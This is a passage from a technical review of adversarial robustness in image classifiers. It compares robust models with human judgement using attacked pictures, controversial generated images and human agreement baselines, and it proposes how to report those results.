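| Zhang and Evans | 8/255 | About 82% | At least 8% clean error, mostly on doubtful pictures |
| Zhang and Evans | 8/255 | About 91% | About 5% clean error, mostly on doubtful pictures |
| Zhang and Sun | 2/255 | 67.49% | The estimated distribution of each class is accurate |
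| Yang and colleagues | 8/255 | 100% on the existing pictures | Original labels stay correct throughout the norm ball |

Unlike these estimates, the estimate of about 90% by Bartoldson and colleagues uses people's answers to attacked pictures. That makes it more relevant to how often attacks change a label, despite the weaknesses of their panel.

### What votes on the originals can't show

Votes on an unaltered picture don't show how people would vote after an attack. Suppose two pictures both receive 30 votes for "cat", 18 for "dog" and two for "frog". In the first, a faint outline could suggest either animal, and a change of 8 steps might make most people see a dog. The second shows the animal from behind, and no change that small would reveal its face. Both have a label uncertainty of 0.76, but the attack could change the majority label of only the first.

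An attack can change a picture's correct label even when the original is clear. If all 50 people call the original a cat, its label uncertainty is 0, but the attacked version could still look like a bird. Even if a tester removes doubtful originals from a test, some attacked pictures may still have the wrong label.

Researchers could test how well votes on the original pictures predict such changes without collecting new votes. Bartoldson and colleagues identified 727 attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that no longer matched their labels, and CIFAR-10H already has about 50 votes on each original. If most of the 727 originals had high label uncertainty, testers could use the existing votes to decide which attacked pictures to check first. If most were clear, the attacks themselves would have caused most of the label changes, and testers would also need to show people the attacked versions of clear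 pictures.

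## Comparing robust models with human judgement

If people's answers set the correct labels, a model with high robust accuracy should agree with people, at least on pictures that people find clear. Some researchers have tested this by checking whether attacks designed to mislead models also sway people. Others have found pictures on which two robust models disagree and asked people which answer is right.

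### Attacked pictures that sway people

Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random high-contrast patterns. Participants then chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. The attack changed colour values by up to 32 steps, four times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and targeted ten networks at once. The researchers put a filter in front of each network to imitate the blur towards the edge of human vision.

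Any noise can cause errors by making a picture harder to see, so the researchers also turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, as a control. The flipped perturbation was just as strong, but it changed the answers of two test models on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. Most participants made more errors with the original perturbation than with the flipped one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what seem to be the same data and puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points.

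In another condition, neither answer was right. For example, people had to choose between "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane that the attack had altered to look like "dog" to a model. They chose the attack's target category more than half the time, so the perturbation did more than hide the aeroplane.

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit. In one experiment, 389 people compared two altered versions of the same picture, such as an omelette pushed towards "cat" in one version and "truck" in the other, and had to pick the more catlike one. When the attack could change each colour value by at most 2 steps, people picked the version pushed towards the class they were asked about 52% of the time. A network that the attack had not used picked it 85.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so these rates are what we would see if the perturbation determined 4% of people's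 choices and 71% of the network's, and the rest were guesses. The effect on people grew as the attack was allowed larger changes. But even at 16 steps, people made few mistakes when they classified a single picture, so these perturbations influenced people without changing the label.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) found far larger effects on people from attacks on robust networks. In the study, 119 people saw pictures for 200 milliseconds, without the patterns afterwards, and chose from nine answers, such as "dog", "crab" and "insect". At an ℓ2 budget of 30, about 90% of answers differed from the original category. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Attacks on an ordinary network of the same design had almost no effect on people. Varying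 the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

An ℓ2 budget of 30 is large for pictures of this size. It corresponds to a typical change of about 20/255 per colour value, while an attack within the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 can't exceed an ℓ2 distance of about 6. The experiment therefore doesn't show that standard ImageNet attacks change what people see. The perturbation also had to be about twice as large to affect people as much as it affected the robust networks. If appearance determines the label, many of these perturbed pictures have a new label, as the invalid CIFAR-10 pictures did.

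All three experiments show that people and models respond to some of the same features, but not that they divide the categories in the same place. On the cat-dog line, two viewers can agree about which direction is more doglike and still switch to "dog" at different points. The attacks also followed the models' predictions, so they wouldn't have searched for changes that matter only to people.

### Pictures that split two models

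To compare the boundaries more directly, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, created images on which two models confidently disagree. For handwritten digits, their program starts with random noise and adjusts it until model A sees a 7 and no 3, while model B sees a 3 and no 7. It tries to raise this score, where p is the probability that a model gives to a digit:

score = min(p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7))

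The score is high only if all four values are high. If they are 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.97, the score is 0.80, which is above the 0.75 that the researchers generally required.

This method doesn't assume that a label stays correct throughout a norm ball, because people label the image after the search has finished. If the image has one correct label, at least one model must be wrong. But if people are divided between 3 and 7, both models' answers may be defensible, so the tester still has to measure how much people agree.

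Golan and colleagues showed 820 images to 30 people, who rated how likely each digit was to be present in each image. Another 60 people did the same for the CIFAR-10 categories. Both sets included some ordinary test images. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average ratings of the other participants did. On CIFAR-10, two adversarially trained networks did better than the ordinary ones, but the best was a network that had learned which images are likely to occur as well as how to classify them. Its lead came from the ordinary photographs, and it had no significant advantage over the adversarially trained networks on the images designed to make models disagree.

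Many of these images looked like noise to people. A model that labels noise as a horse is clearly wrong, but we learn little from that mistake about where the model divides horses from cats. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, by Itay Reznik and colleagues, avoids most of this problem by using BigGAN, an image generator trained to produce pictures resembling ImageNet photographs.

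The researchers took four ImageNet models, two convolutional networks and two transformers, all adversarially trained at 4/255. They assigned each model in a pair a different category, such as "lion" and "race car". A search program then adjusted the generator's inputs until each model gave a high probability to its own category. The program used only the models' outputs, so gradient masking couldn't interfere with the search.

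The other six categories were indigo bird, tailed frog, golden retriever, container ship, garbage truck and military plane. Four models make six pairs, and there are 56 ways to assign a different one of the eight categories to each model in a pair. With three images for each combination, the total was 1,008 images.

Sixty people, recruited through Prolific, judged 168 images each, so every image received ten judgements. Participants chose between the two models' categories, without knowing where the options came from, and marked each answer as "certain", "hesitating" or "guessing". They had no time limit. The table compares each model with individual human choices on the 504 images designed to split it from another model:

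| Predictor | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack, 4/255) | Individual choices matched |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% |
| Majority of the other nine participants | | 85.0% to 86.8% |

### Why the targeted models average 50%

The design forces the two models' scores to average 50%, so that average doesn't show that the models were guessing. The models gave opposite answers on every image, and people chose between those two answers, so every human choice matched exactly one model. Two excellent models that disagreed on one image in a thousand would also average 50% on the images where they disagreed. The scores therefore don't measure how often these models agree with people on images in general.

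The experiment could have singled out one model as closest to human judgement. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants who shared one model's preferences but varied as much as real people do, that model matched 85.5% to 87.9% of individual choices. With real participants, no model came close to this, and the most robust, Swin-L, did no better than ResNet-101, whose robust accuracy was 20 points lower.

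A second measure also accounted for how confident people and models were. It runs from −1 to 1, with values near 0 if there is no relationship. The two convolutional networks scored significantly above 0 (0.10 and 0.15), but the transformers did not. So the convolutional networks tended slightly towards people's answers when the networks and people were both confident.

### Disagreement between people as the yardstick

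A model can't match every person's choice if people disagree. Suppose 80% of people call an image a lion and 20% call it a race car. A model that answers "lion" matches 80% of choices, and no single answer can do better, so 80% is a fair target for predicting people's choices. A typical viewer would do worse, because two randomly chosen people give the same answer only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

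Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust models from RobustBench, which they hadn't used to make the images. The design didn't determine these models' scores, and each could have agreed with people on every image. On average, the models matched 67.3% of individual people's choices, with a range of 60.7% to 73.2% across models. Two people matched each other 81.3% of the time, which is 14.0 percentage points higher (95% interval 11.9 to 16.0). The models agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so they didn't share a single non-human way of classifying the images.

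Ambiguous images can't explain this gap, because the people and the models judged the same images, and the 81.3% already reflects people's disagreements. The images were also fairly clear when people had only two options. On average, 8.8 of the ten participants gave the more popular answer, whereas about 6.2 would have done so if everyone had guessed.

The researchers also checked the four targeted models on two subsets of the data. On images where all ten people agreed, the models matched 45.3% to 54.5% of choices. On answers that people marked "certain", the models matched 48.0% to 52.6%, while the majority of the other participants matched about 93%. The models' average must again be near 50%, so their scores matter less than the fact that such images exist. If participants had been guessing, all ten would have agreed on only about two of the 1,008 images. On nearly every unanimous image,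 therefore, people shared a real preference that one of the two models contradicted.

### What the experiment leaves open

The images are deliberately difficult, so agreement on ordinary photographs would presumably be much higher than 67.3%. The 17 additional models were trained similarly to the four targeted ones, so images that exposed faults in the four may be unusually hard for the other 17 too. People had an advantage because nobody can search two people's visual systems for pictures they would disagree on. A test made of such pictures might make people look less consistent.

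The participants also had only two options. If an image looks like neither a lion nor a race car but has yellowish fur, all ten people might choose "lion". They would agree on the better of two poor answers, which is weaker evidence than agreement on what the image shows.

Earlier research shows how much the answer options can matter. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could often predict the labels that models give to adversarial images, even images that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found that this agreement was weak and varied widely between people and images. The paper attributes much of it to educated guesses based on features such as colour, and reports that agreement fell to near chance in experiments that controlled for the choice of images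 and answer options. The "certain" ratings in the experiment by Reznik and colleagues reduce this concern, but a "neither" option would have addressed it better.

The eight categories are mostly easy to tell apart, so the results don't show how well models and people agree on similar dog breeds. All the models came from the same ImageNet test, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and the researchers had only one trained copy of each. The experiment shows that robust models differ from people, but because it included no ordinary models, it can't show whether adversarial training made that difference larger or smaller.

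### How many images a model assigns to a category

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compared models with people in another way. They studied all the inputs that a model assigns to a category with more than 90% confidence. To sample this region for "cat", they start with random noise and adjust it until the model is confident enough. They then estimate the region's dimension from the spread of the samples:

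dimension = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the dimension is 3. If the variances are 8, 1 and 1, the dimension is only about 1.5, because most of the variation is in one direction.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so the region for each category can have at most that many dimensions. It had about 3,060 in an ordinary network and about 250 in the most robust networks. Real photographs of one category had a dimension of about 10. Across 18 networks, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. ImageNet models showed the same trend, with an ordinary network having more than 130,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions.

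The researchers argue that this explains why small attacks succeed. A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any picture, so an attacker can reach it with a small change. In their simplified model, the average squared distance from a random picture to the region falls from about 500 when the region has few dimensions to about 50 when it has all 3,072.

The samples also looked more meaningful when the dimension was low. A network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer in regions with dimensions of 80 to 140. A network with 43% robust accuracy produced only noise, in regions with dimensions of about 1,400 to 3,000. However, the researchers judged the samples by eye and didn't ask a panel to label them.

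The comparison with people is less direct than it seems. People recognise cats in photographs, in drawings and under a layer of noise, so the images they would call a cat vary more than a collection of cat photographs. The sampling method may also exaggerate the contrast between models. If a model becomes confident after a tiny change, the sample is still almost pure noise, which varies in every direction. Robust networks also give only 60% to 70% confidence to typical test pictures that they label correctly, so the 90% threshold leaves out many real pictures of cats.

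### Closer to human vision, or only more stable?

These results have led to two interpretations of adversarial training. It may make models' perception more like people's, or it may only keep their outputs stable within the norm balls used in training.

The best evidence for the first interpretation comes from Gaziv and colleagues, who compared ordinary and robust networks of the same design and found that only attacks on the robust ones changed what people saw. Golan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results also favour adversarially trained networks over ordinary ones. Reznik and colleagues cite similar evidence that images made using robust networks gave researchers stronger control over monkeys' brain responses. The fall in dimension also fits this interpretation, but it is weaker evidence because people didn't judge the samples.

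The second interpretation starts from the training, which rewards a stable answer near each training picture but gives no direct guidance about images further away, where most of the generated images presumably lie. Robust models can also do worse than ordinary ones on invariance examples. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, networks trained on pictures overlaid with geometric masks stayed stable when the masks had new shapes, but not when they had new colours.

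Reznik and colleagues tested 17 additional models, and those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often. But the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship, since with so few models a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. The models' robust accuracies also covered a limited range, from 38.8% to 61.4% under AutoAttack.

Most of this evidence is compatible with both interpretations. Some adversarial training seems to bring a model closer to people, but further gains in robust accuracy may not. Gaziv and colleagues found such a pattern when they varied the training budget. Attacks on networks trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3 affected people more than attacks on networks trained at 1. Training at 10 brought no further improvement, and attacks on those networks disrupted people's answers less for a given size of change.

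A direct test would be to run ordinary versions of the same networks on the 1,008 generated images. Reznik and colleagues have published the images and the human answers, so the test wouldn't need a new panel. If the ordinary networks also matched about 67% of people's choices, robust training would have made no difference on these images. If they matched far fewer, robust training would have helped, though it still left a gap between the models and people.

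### Reporting agreement next to robust accuracy

A tester should report agreement with people as a separate result, because a single combined score could hide a weakness in either. For the 17 models, the main figures would be:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Robust accuracy under AutoAttack, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 38.8% to 61.4% |
| Agreement between a model and one person | 67.3% on average |
| Agreement between two people | 81.3% |
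| Majority of nine people predicting a tenth | 85.9% |
| Agreement expected from guessing | 50% |

The tester can also express agreement as a share of what a typical person achieves:

relative agreement = (model–person agreement − chance) / (person–person agreement − chance)

For the 17 models, this ratio is (67.3 − 50) / (81.3 − 50), or about 0.55. A model that always gives the most popular answer can score above 1, because it agrees with people more often than a typical person does. Subtracting chance makes tests with two and nine options easier to compare, but it doesn't correct for differences in how hard the images are.

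The report should therefore say how the tester chose the images, and whether any of them targeted the model under test. It should list results for ordinary photographs, attacked pictures and images designed to make models disagree in separate rows. If the tester compares two models only on images where they disagree, the report should say that their scores have to average 50%. An ordinary network of the same design gives a useful baseline. People should have a "neither" option, and the report should state how long they could look at each image. The margin of error should allow for the choice of both people and images, as Reznik and colleagues' intervals do.

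For attacked pictures, the tester can reuse the votes from the panel that checked the labels. To do this, the tester weights the sampled failures and successes by their shares of the whole test.
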